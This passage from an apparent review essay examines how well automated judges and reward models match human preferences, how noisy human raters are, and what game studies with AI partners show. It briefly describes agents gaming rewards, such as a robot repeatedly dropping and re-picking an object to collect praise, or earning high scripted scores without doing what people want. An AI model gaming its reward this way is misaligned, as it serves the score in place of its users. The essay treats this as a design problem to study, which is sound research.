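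On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the selective method judged 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It judged 55.7% of pairs on a dataset of summaries with a target of 90%. The method also met its targets at least 90% of the time when the labeled pairs and the new pairs came from different models.

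A developer could send the remaining pairs to people, although the method doesn't include this step. For 10,000 Arena pairs at the 85% target, people would label about 3,680, plus the 500 needed to set the threshold. Dropping the remaining pairs instead could distort a comparison of models, since the comparison would use only pairs that are easy for the judge.

People agree less on the pairs that the method skips. Jung and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair and found that, on average, 81.5% of the labels matched the majority on skipped pairs, compared with 90.2% on judged pairs. Random labels would have matched the majority about 69% to 75% of the time, depending on the number of labels. People therefore still share some opinions on the skipped pairs, and a panel could identify those opinions.

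The guarantee applies to the average over all judged pairs. The disagreements it allows, on 15% of pairs, could all involve one kind of question or favor one model. Because the guarantee concerns agreement with human labels, it does not protect against errors that people and the judge share.

### Whether people still add anything

An automated judge can easily match the level of human agreement when people barely agree. Two researchers agreed 53% of the time before Baig and colleagues filtered their data, so a judge that tossed a coin would have come within three percentage points of that rate.

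The inference can also fail when people agree fairly often. Consider two invented cases with 100 pairs each:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | unanimous on 36 pairs, evenly split on 64 | split 80–20 on every pair |
| Judge's choices | matches people on all 36 unanimous pairs | matches the majority on 80 pairs |
| Two people agree | 68% | 68% |
| Judge and a person agree | 68% | 68% |
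| Pairs on which the judge opposes the majority | 0 | 20 |

The judge does as well as a second person in both cases. In case 1 it misses nothing that people in general agree on, but in case 2 it opposes a four-to-one majority on 20 pairs. A panel of five people would identify the majority's choice on about 94% of pairs, while the judge would stay at 80% if it made the same errors each time, and those errors might all favor one system.

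A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. One that always chose the majority's answer in case 2 would agree with a random person 80% of the time, while two people would agree 68% of the time. The automated signal in the first section's example likewise predicted a person's ratings better than another person's ratings did. GPT-4 also agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other on MT-Bench, but people could still add information. For example, if people had split about 89–11 on every pair, they would have agreed with each other 81% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% agreement with them would mean that it opposed the majority on about 6% of pairs.

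Two human labels per pair are not enough to tell the cases apart. When there are only two options, the agreement rates determine how often both people oppose the judge, which is 16 pairs out of 100 in both cases. Five labels per pair would show the difference, because all five people would oppose the judge on about 2 pairs in case 1 and about 7 in case 2.

If the data look like case 1, the judge can replace people for estimating what most people prefer, at least on similar outputs. A developer would still need occasional human labels to check whether the judge still predicts majority preference on outputs from new models. If the 64 evenly split pairs reflect stable personal tastes, the judge's single verdict on each would be wrong for half of the users.

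## Repeated judgments and disagreement between raters

When people split evenly over two answers, asking the same people again can help to show whether they have firm preferences or are guessing.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on information about the participant's life and preferences. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

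| First choice | Preferred the same answer three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants could also rate the answers as about the same, so some of the changes may involve ties rather than reversals. With only 75 choices, even if all were independent, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

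The 68% is not necessarily a limit on how well a model can predict these choices. Someone who picks their usual favorite from each pair 80% of the time will repeat only 68% of their choices, but a model that always predicts the favorite will be right 80% of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger repeat study, although it did not involve AI outputs. They asked 404 people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 choices, up to three days apart. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. Depending on the choice, people deviated from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. Two answers from the same person would therefore match roughly 68% to 89% of the time. People were more consistent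 when nearly all the features favored one patient.

Some of the changes were systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Some participants also relied on fewer features as the study went on. Whether they were getting tired or had worked out what mattered to them can't be determined from their choices alone.

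A rater for *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, was even less consistent. The rater predicted which answers people had preferred during conversations with AI, including one conversation the rater had held weeks earlier. The rater matched 60.0% of their own choices and an average of 63.6% of other people's. This result comes from only one person and one conversation, but it shows that people can find their own earlier choices as hard to predict as a stranger's.

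People can also be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, and their ratings stayed highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay. Agreement between people was much lower. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for several raters and for scales, was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Much of the disagreement about meaning therefore probably reflected lasting differences between people rather than noise.

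### Whether raters have a preference at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences before combining their answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Response | What it reflects | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers because the task requires it | Repeat the identical item later |
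| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the item or misunderstood the task | Reverse the order of the answers, and look for high scores for obvious failures |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real opinion, though perhaps not a settled one | Check that it survives repetition and rewording and fits the person's other answers |

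These tests can't always separate the categories, since someone with no preference may also respond differently to a reworded item. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also consider the content, and classify a large change as a non-attitude if they can't think of a reason anyone would care.

The researchers applied this to PRISM, in which people scored answers on a scale up to 100. In 44 cases, a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.

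These cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to the same text, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for their large score gaps. They started with 136 gaps among 683 pairs with nearly identical prompts, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers. In most of the others, the person had given different scores to two different answers.

Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time either. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), after the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, all the answers shown come from the model the person preferred. Two identical answers could therefore appear together, and someone who had to choose one might score them differently just to record a choice.

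For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the average rating was also higher for the first prompt (79.6) than for the second (64.7), so part of the difference may reflect a reading of the text that raters shared.

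Rewording the instructions doesn't always affect agreement much. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten people rated items under differently worded instructions, and agreement remained high, with a kappa of 0.80.

### The 18.6% result

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent PluriHarms raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But "inconsistent" here does not mean that people changed their answers, because they did not rate identical prompts twice. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person:

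**inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random**

This measure gives lower consistency scores to people who distinguish between prompts on the same theme. Suppose two people's ratings vary equally overall, and both rate five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a question about staying safe to a request for instructions. One gives 90 every time, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second person counts as far less consistent, even if both would repeat their own ratings exactly a week later. In their analysis of prompt pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues count such distinctions as consistent when one prompt is clearly worse than the other and the ratings differ by more than 15 points in the right direction.

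The measure may also favor strict raters. Someone who considers almost everything on a dangerous theme harmful will give high ratings that vary little within the theme. This could help explain the correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that correlation as evidence that inconsistent raters are too permissive.

The paper also says that removing inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by 13 points, but 13.19 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

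The source of the 18.6% is also unclear. An appendix describes simulated panels of five people. Seventeen labels changed when the panels included only raters from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they included only raters from the less consistent half. The appendix does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, or how many labels would have changed with a random half of the raters. The result shows that majority labels depend on who is on the panel, but it is weak evidence that the people removed had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also do not establish whether removing them would improve a reward model.

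Their proposal to repeat identical items would provide better evidence at little cost. For 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the original $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random. It is too few to compare ordinary raters precisely, because a 70% match rate measured on 20 items has a standard error of about 10 points.

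### Ten reasons for disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement between raters reflects different preferences rather than mistakes. They studied two datasets with several human labels per pair of answers. After setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these divided pairs and classified the causes:

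| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows different interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
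| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement over one pair can have several causes. The table suggests that people disagree about length even though they prefer longer answers on average. It also suggests that better fact-checking could resolve some disagreements, since errors played a part in 14% to 24% of them.

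The cause of disagreement can't be inferred from its amount alone. If four people all favored the same answer but each picked the other by mistake 12% of the time, they would still be divided on 40% of pairs, about as many as in MultiPref. The argument therefore depends on the researchers' classification of the disagreements, which they based on the texts without interviewing the raters. They also didn't classify pairs on which everyone agreed. Answers often differ in length, so length can look like the cause of a disagreement that came from a careless click. Having the divided pairs rated again would show how many of these disagreements persist.

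Standard reward models' scores are not useful for predicting when people will disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to identify pairs of answers that divided raters by how close the two scores were, and the AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. An automated judge named a winner on 73.8% of divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of pairs with a clear human preference. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

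If three out of four people prefer one of two answers, an automated judge meant to predict the majority should choose it. A judge causes more trouble when it always takes the same side of a dispute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the 50 WildBench prompts they predicted would be most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's automated judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that model lost in five of them. A model that asks for clarification would therefore get a lower score even if many users wanted it to ask.

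### Lasting differences between people

Researchers have tried to make reward models represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested one version of this method, it identified pairs of answers that divided raters a little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets. But it predicted individual choices with only 53% and 57% accuracy, compared with 66% and 68% for a standard Bradley–Terry model. Their improved version raised the AUCs to 0.62 and 0.58 but only matched the standard model's accuracy, so better predictions of disagreement did not make it better than the standard model at predicting individual choices.

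*Jury learning*, a method from Gordon and colleagues (2022), predicts how individual annotators would label an item and lets a developer choose whose predicted votes count. This makes sense only if differences between annotators are stable enough for a model to learn.

The kidney study provides some evidence that they do. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's choices and tested them on other choices by the same person. These networks made fewer errors than a GPT-2 language model trained on all participants' choices. The personal and shared models also differed in design and training data, so the improvement may not come only from personalization. For chatbot answers, Movva and colleagues learned personal formatting weights, which improved predictions by at most 1.1%.

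Only one person judged each prompt in PRISM, which makes it hard to separate people's tastes from other influences. If two people choose different kinds of answers, it may be because they asked different questions. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, and its median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Researchers can therefore check whether the same people keep disagreeing in the same way.

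Before building that dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four answers to each, some written to express traditional or secular values, or to emphasize security or self-expression. People's average scores on these two scales varied widely within every country. Part of that variation must be noise, because each average rests on only about seven choices if the prompts were evenly divided between the scales. If people chose at random among the three value-coded answers, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

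Disagreement also depends on which answers people can choose from. When models generated four answers independently, only 15% of the sets included at least one answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this share to 60%.

More direct evidence of lasting differences comes from another task, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four annotators agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.31 to 0.41), and each had their own habits. For example, one chose "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed, which random mistakes would not produce.

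Raters tend to disagree more where taste matters more. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared AI-written reports agreed less on the arts (kappa 0.35) than on law (kappa 0.50). Differences in personal taste could explain this gap, but each person's own judgments may also be less consistent for reports about art.

### Consistent answers to a different question

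A rater can give the same answers every time and still not be measuring what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Suppose a developer asks which of two replies to a grieving user is more helpful. One rater always chooses the more informative reply, and another always chooses the more comforting one. Both would be consistent if asked again, and their disagreement would look like personal taste. Yet they might agree on both answers if the developer asked separately which reply was more informative and which was more comforting.

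In a similar study, *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) had annotators compare written texts. The annotators agreed more about single qualities, such as readability and logic, than about which text was better overall. Judging those qualities first also increased their agreement on the overall choice. Some apparent disagreement about quality may therefore come from an unclear question.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that they answered the intended question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study that classified television violence by detailed rules. The coders agreed closely, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept. If every rater misreads a question in the same way, the misreading becomes part of the shared residual.

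Asking raters for their reasons may reveal a misreading, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence of why someone made a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer. They could not see the two answers side by side at that point and may have forgotten the details, or they may have been reluctant to object. Some explanations still described the answer the person had really chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary.

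Letting people review their own labels can reveal some mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels for pairs of sentences, then checked their own and each other's explanations. For 92 of 153 rejected "neutral" labels, only the other annotators objected. The original annotators may have missed their own mistakes or interpreted the sentences differently from the others.

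### What each design measures

| Design | What it measures | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| The same person judges the same pair twice | Occasion noise | Personal taste from shared standards |
| Several people judge each pair once | Agreement between people | Personal taste from occasion noise |
| Several people judge each pair twice | Noise, personal taste and shared standards | Shared bias from value information |
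| Two random halves of a panel judge the same items | How reproducible the panel's average is | Shared bias from value information |
| One person rates different prompts on one theme | How much the ratings vary within the theme | Noise from real distinctions between prompts |

The three-day memory study measured occasion noise but not personal taste, because each participant judged answers to their own questions. It also contains evidence that people share standards that existing automated judges miss. A model trained on some participants' choices predicted 72.8% of other participants' strong preferences, while an automated judge predicted 59.6%.

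Shared preferences can be highly reproducible even when individual choices are noisy. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertisements in AI responses and repeatedly split the data into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of 0.966 for unlabeled ads and 0.975 for labeled ones.

Of these studies, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* comes closest to separating noise, personal differences and shared standards, but its raters judged similarity rather than preference. To separate the same three things in preferences, a researcher would need many people to judge the same pairs of answers twice, several days apart, and an automated score for every answer.

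## Experiments with agents in games and simulated worlds

A game produces an exact score for every round, and people can play many rounds with the same AI partner. Researchers can therefore check how well the score predicts players' opinions of a partner, and whether those opinions stay the same when they play with it again.

### Warmth and score in Coins

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied a game called Coins. Two players of different colors move around a small room where coins in both colors keep appearing. A player earns one point for any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin was their color. Taking any coin always benefits a player in the short run, but the pair does best if each player leaves the other's coins alone.

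The researchers trained AI players by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns through trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Selfish agents earned reward only for their own points, while prosocial agents earned it equally for their own and their partner's points and learned to avoid the partner's coins. Each type also had a clumsy version that made about half of its moves at random, for four agents in all.

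Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents for money. In study 1, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds, three with each agent. After every round they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed, and after every second round they said which of the last two agents they preferred. Study 2 repeated this with 99 people and a different scoring rule. In study 3, each of 301 people played one round with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

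The table gives the share of the variation in people's preferences that each predictor explained, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Predictor | Study 1: stated preference | Study 2: stated preference | Study 3: choice to play again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Which agents the participant had met | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

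A model that used both score and perceptions would explain at least as much as perceptions alone, so perceptions added at least 0.07, 0.28 and 0.14 to what the score explained in the three studies. Warmth accounted for most of what perceptions added.

The score's predictive power probably fell between studies 1 and 2 because the scoring rule changed. Study 2 added two points to every outcome for both players, so that nobody could lose points. A participant's new score is therefore the old score plus two points for every coin that either player picks up. When a partner took a participant's coin, the participant's score fell by two points in study 1 but did not change in study 2. People still disliked partners who took their coins, but the score no longer reflected these thefts as losses. The payment per point also fell from 10 cents to 2, so the scoring rule may not be the whole explanation.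 Still, how much of people's judgments the score leaves unexplained depends partly on how the designer defined the score.

People's ratings of an agent were fairly consistent from one round to the next. In study 1, the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.56 for "intelligent" to 0.77 for "well-intentioned". The 0.77 is probably a misprint, because its reported confidence interval is 0.66 to 0.73. In study 2, the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. Occasion noise was therefore far from the largest of the four parts of a rating, but these figures don't separate personal taste from shared opinions.

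### Whether a log could replace the rating

Perceived warmth is itself a human judgment, and people made that judgment shortly before they stated their preference. Someone who enjoyed a round may call the partner warm for that reason, in which case the researchers asked for nearly the same opinion twice. So the result doesn't give developers an easy substitute for asking people what they prefer.

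Warmth ratings also largely reflected whether an agent took its partner's coins. That was the main difference between the prosocial agents, which people in study 1 gave an average warmth of 2.52 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the selfish agents, which they gave 0.75. The game could log these thefts as easily as it logs points, but the researchers did not test thefts as a predictor.

The middle row of the table provides a partial test. Its predictor, which agents someone had met, captures every average difference between the four agents, including how often they stole. Perceptions improved on this predictor by only 0.05 to 0.09. That gap could come from people reacting differently to the same behavior, but it could also come from changes in an agent's behavior between rounds, which a log could record.

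A log of thefts might also explain why, in studies 1 and 2, people tended to prefer the partner they considered less competent when perceived warmth was equal. McKee and colleagues had not expected this and left the explanation to later work. A clumsy thief may do less damage, and participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the skillful one.

Some reactions would be harder to find in a log of the partner's behavior. Several participants felt guilty about taking coins from timid partners, even though this raised their own scores, and one tried to take fewer points from a partner that had been "too nice".

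### Adding thefts to the prediction

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, included thefts among their predictors. In their game, a person and an AI agent each steer a marker around a circular arena to intercept moving targets worth different numbers of points, aiming for a high team score. A target disappears when either player reaches it. Each of the 287 participants played with two agents when targets were scarce and again when targets were plentiful, and each time chose the agent they preferred.

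All five agents planned up to three targets ahead:

- Ignorant paid no attention to which target the person was heading for.
- Omit left out any target the person was about to reach.
- Divide did the same and also stayed in the half of the arena the person wasn't using.
- Delay worked like Omit but paused before choosing a new target.
- Bottom-Feeder worked like Omit but went for the least valuable targets.

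When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant had the highest scores, and teams with Omit came close behind. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. People chose Omit far more often than Ignorant. They picked Omit in 65% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 62% when they were plentiful, compared with 20% and 23% for Ignorant. A developer who looked only at team scores could easily have released Ignorant, the least popular agent, for almost no gain in score.

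Mayer and colleagues then predicted individual choices from five quantities the game logged: the person's score, the agent's score, the gap between them, the number of targets the agent stole, and how often the two players' paths crossed. These predicted 62% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight questionnaire answers predicted 84% of choices when targets were scarce and 81% when they were plentiful.

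Logging thefts therefore did not eliminate the questionnaire's advantage. But the questionnaire asked whether the agent was fun to play with and whether the person and the agent had been a team, which comes close to asking which agent the person liked. As in Coins, part of the advantage may come from asking for the same opinion twice.

The five logged quantities also missed things that a better log could capture. Based on the published percentages for each pair of agents, always guessing the more popular of the two would have been right about 70% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because the guesses are tested on the same choices they are based on. Even so, the agents' names seem to predict preferences better than the game data did. The agents must have differed in ways that mattered to people but weren't covered by the five measures, such as how much space they left the player.

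Neither player's score had a clear effect on preference once the model included the other quantities. Players liked an agent less when the gap between the two scores was large, especially if the agent was ahead. They also liked it less for thefts when targets were scarce. Players could see all the scores on the screen, so they didn't prefer partners who let them contribute simply because they were unaware of the team's result. This preference therefore looks more like information about what people value than a mistake, although nobody asked the participants to reconsider their choices.

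### Hanabi and metrics that need no people

Asking people about every version of an agent during training would be far too slow. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for measurements of AI agents playing with each other that would predict how people rate those agents.

They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. The team tries to play cards of each color in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game. Players can communicate only by using a turn to give a limited hint, such as pointing out every red card in the partner's hand.

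Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was practice. The eight agents included one that played at random. After each set of games, participants answered six questions about teamwork, such as whether they trusted the agent and understood its intentions, and the researchers added up the answers to get a teamwork rating. Participants earned a dollar for each point in their average game score, so they had a reason to care about how they scored.

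| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating, all eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Team score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's average score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's average score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's move is related to the other's next move | 0.52 | 0.33 |
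| How often the agent discards a card it knows it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| How often the agent plays a card it knows is wrong | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The team's actual score explains about 12% of the variance in ratings (a correlation of 0.35, squared), or 4% without the random agent. Several measurements that required no human players explain as much or more, but the best of them explains only about 27%, or 11% without the random agent.

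Siu and colleagues find it surprising that an agent's scores with other AI agents can predict ratings better than its scores with people. Luck may be part of the explanation, because each person's score comes from just three games, while the AI-only scores are averages over many. When the random agent is left out, an agent's score with a copy of itself predicts ratings slightly less well than the human team's score does.

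### What eight agents can show

Each AI-only measurement has one value per agent, so the study's 482 ratings, two from each person, correspond to only eight values of each measurement. More participants would make each agent's average rating more precise but would not add agents to compare.

One unusual agent can therefore reverse a correlation or nearly remove it. Without the random agent, the correlation for variety of actions changes from −0.09 to 0.30, and the one for scores with unrelated AI agents almost disappears. When all eight agents are included, two with short games make it look as if people like partners who play cards they know are wrong. The random agent lost so quickly that it rarely had enough information to know a card was wrong, so it had one of the lowest rates of this mistake and also the lowest ratings. HolmesBot, a rule-based agent, had short games for similar reasons.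 Without both agents, the correlation between this mistake and ratings is −0.16.

The significance tests treat every rating as independent evidence. A stricter test would compare each agent's average rating with its measurement. With seven agents, two unrelated quantities have a correlation of at least 0.75, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. But correlations between averages would also be larger than the ones in the table, so it's unclear which measurements would pass.

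The measurement with the highest correlation also has an advantage in how it was fitted. Siu and colleagues reasonably expected people to prefer a moderate relationship between consecutive moves, so they fitted an upside-down parabola instead of a straight line. A parabola has more freedom than a line to match eight values.

Many of the measurements were also closely related, because the researchers used existing agents instead of designing ones that differed in a single respect. When they put all the measurements into one model, the estimates were unstable, so the study can't show how much of people's opinion the measurements together would fail to predict.

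### Moves that look irrational

Discarding a card that you know you could play gives up a guaranteed point, and playing a card you know is wrong brings the team closer to losing. Game theorists call such moves *dominated*, meaning some other move is better whatever the partner does. Siu and colleagues considered only the immediate result of a move, since people can't look far ahead.

They estimate that discarding playable cards on one more turn in every hundred is associated with a teamwork rating 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. But apart from the random agent, no agent made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of its turns, so the estimate extends beyond what participants saw. Across the range they saw, the estimated difference is about 4.5 points. The agents also differed in many other ways, so the discards may not have caused the lower ratings.

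Better evidence comes from a button that participants could press when their partner's last move seemed questionable. The researchers gave no examples of such moves. Of the presses after a discard, 13% came when the agent had discarded a card that its information showed was playable, and of the presses after a played card, 43% came when its information showed the card was wrong. Agents rarely made either move in AI-only games, so people seem to notice them. Measuring how strongly people react would also require knowing how often such moves passed without a press.

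These complaints may be mistaken when a move pays off later. Siu and colleagues mention move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which observers first took for an error and later recognized as decisive. They suggest training collaborative agents to avoid moves that look irrational, or explaining the moves to people beforehand. An agent trained to avoid such moves could play worse to satisfy a shared misperception. Explanations would also help show whether people still object once they understand the reason for a move.

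Computers can count dominated moves without human help, but the idea for this measure, like FrontierCode's criteria, came from people. The researchers chose it because players in an earlier Hanabi study had reacted strongly to apparently irrational play.

### What "good" means to a learning agent

People can also give an agent feedback while it is still learning. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a common arrangement in which a person watches the agent and reacts immediately to its decisions. The designer then has to decide what a "good" or "bad" refers to. Reinforcement learning offers three main possibilities:

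- The *reward* is the immediate payoff of a step.
- The *action value*, Q, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes an action and then continues as usual. Later rewards often count for less.
- The *advantage* is Q − V, where V is the total the agent can expect from its present situation if it behaves as it usually does. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than the agent's current average.

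Suppose someone asks a simulated robot to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, and the robot earns 10 points for finishing and nothing otherwise. At first it picks up the right object half the time and then finishes 60% of the time. If it picks up the wrong object, it always fails. Picking up the roll then has an action value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot's usual behavior is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the advantage is 3. After some training, it picks up the right object 90% of the time and then finishes 90% of the time:

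| What the feedback measures | Picking up the roll, early in training | Picking up the roll, later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 |
| Action value | 6 | 9 |
| Advantage | 3 | 0.9 |

Some researchers have treated human feedback as reward. The agent then tries to collect as much praise as possible, which can go wrong if people praise intermediate steps. A robot that people praise for picking up a roll may drop it and pick it up again, unless they criticize the drop at least as strongly.

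In TAMER (2009), Knox and Stone treat human feedback as a judgment of an action's long-run value. The agent learns to predict how a person would respond to each action and chooses the one with the best predicted response. It doesn't add up future praise, because Knox and Stone assume the person has already considered the consequences.

COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats human feedback as a measure of advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behavior. Praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. The algorithm allows for praise to fade as good behavior becomes normal.

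The case for COACH rests on evidence about how people give feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues found that trainers gave the same decision positive or negative feedback depending on how the learner was behaving at the time. Earlier methods had mostly assumed that feedback depended only on the behavior the person wanted to teach. In the example, a trainer who praises improvement will give the robot less and less praise for picking up the roll. TAMER could then rate the action lower, even though the action's value has risen from 6 to 9.

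This can also affect measurements of noise based on repeated ratings. A person who praises an action in March and ignores it in June may have judged it both times against what they had come to expect of the agent. If the record doesn't identify which version of the agent they were watching, their ratings will look inconsistent.

### Training on human feedback in the Playhouse

DeepMind's Playhouse is a simulated home where one player types requests and questions and another responds to them. A person might ask for a row of yellow fruit or ask what color a toy is. Writing a program to score the responses is hard because people phrase requests in many ways and words like "near" have no exact boundary.

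In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) started with an agent trained to imitate recordings of people. Raters then watched recorded sessions and marked the moments when the player carrying out the request made progress toward the goal or moved away from it. They made about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 sessions.

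Two Playhouse sessions quickly become too different to form a preference pair, so the researchers compared moments within a single session. Their reward model gives a score, U, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. If a rater marked progress between two moments, the later one should have the higher score, and if the rater marked a setback, the lower. The agent's reward for each step is the change in this score:

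**reward = U(after the step) − U(before the step)**

Over a session, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so dropping the roll and picking it up again earns nothing extra unless it raises the final score. Like COACH, this method treats feedback as relative, but it compares each moment with the one before it rather than with the agent's usual behavior.

In live five-minute sessions, people judged the resulting agent successful 89% of the time. This was about 92% or 93% of the rate for human players (the paper gives both figures) and significantly higher than the rate for the agent trained by imitation alone.

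In a scripted test, agents had to put one object next to another, and a program checked the result. The agent trained on human feedback succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent, although it had never received a reward from that program. This makes it less likely that the agent had simply learned to exploit habits that raters share, which was a concern because people had supplied both the training marks and the final evaluations.

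The researchers also trained agents on rewards from six scripted tasks. These agents did well on the same six tasks but poorly in 162 scenarios taken from real sessions, where people judged whether they had succeeded. This shows that agents can earn high automated scores without learning to do what people want, but it doesn't isolate the value of human judgment. The scripted tasks used computer-generated wording and covered only a few skills, while the human feedback came from sessions with far more varied requests. Training an agent on human feedback for the six scripted tasks alone could help separate the effect of human judgment from that of task variety. In practice the two are hard to separate, because automated scoring of varied requests would require someone to write a program for each new kind.

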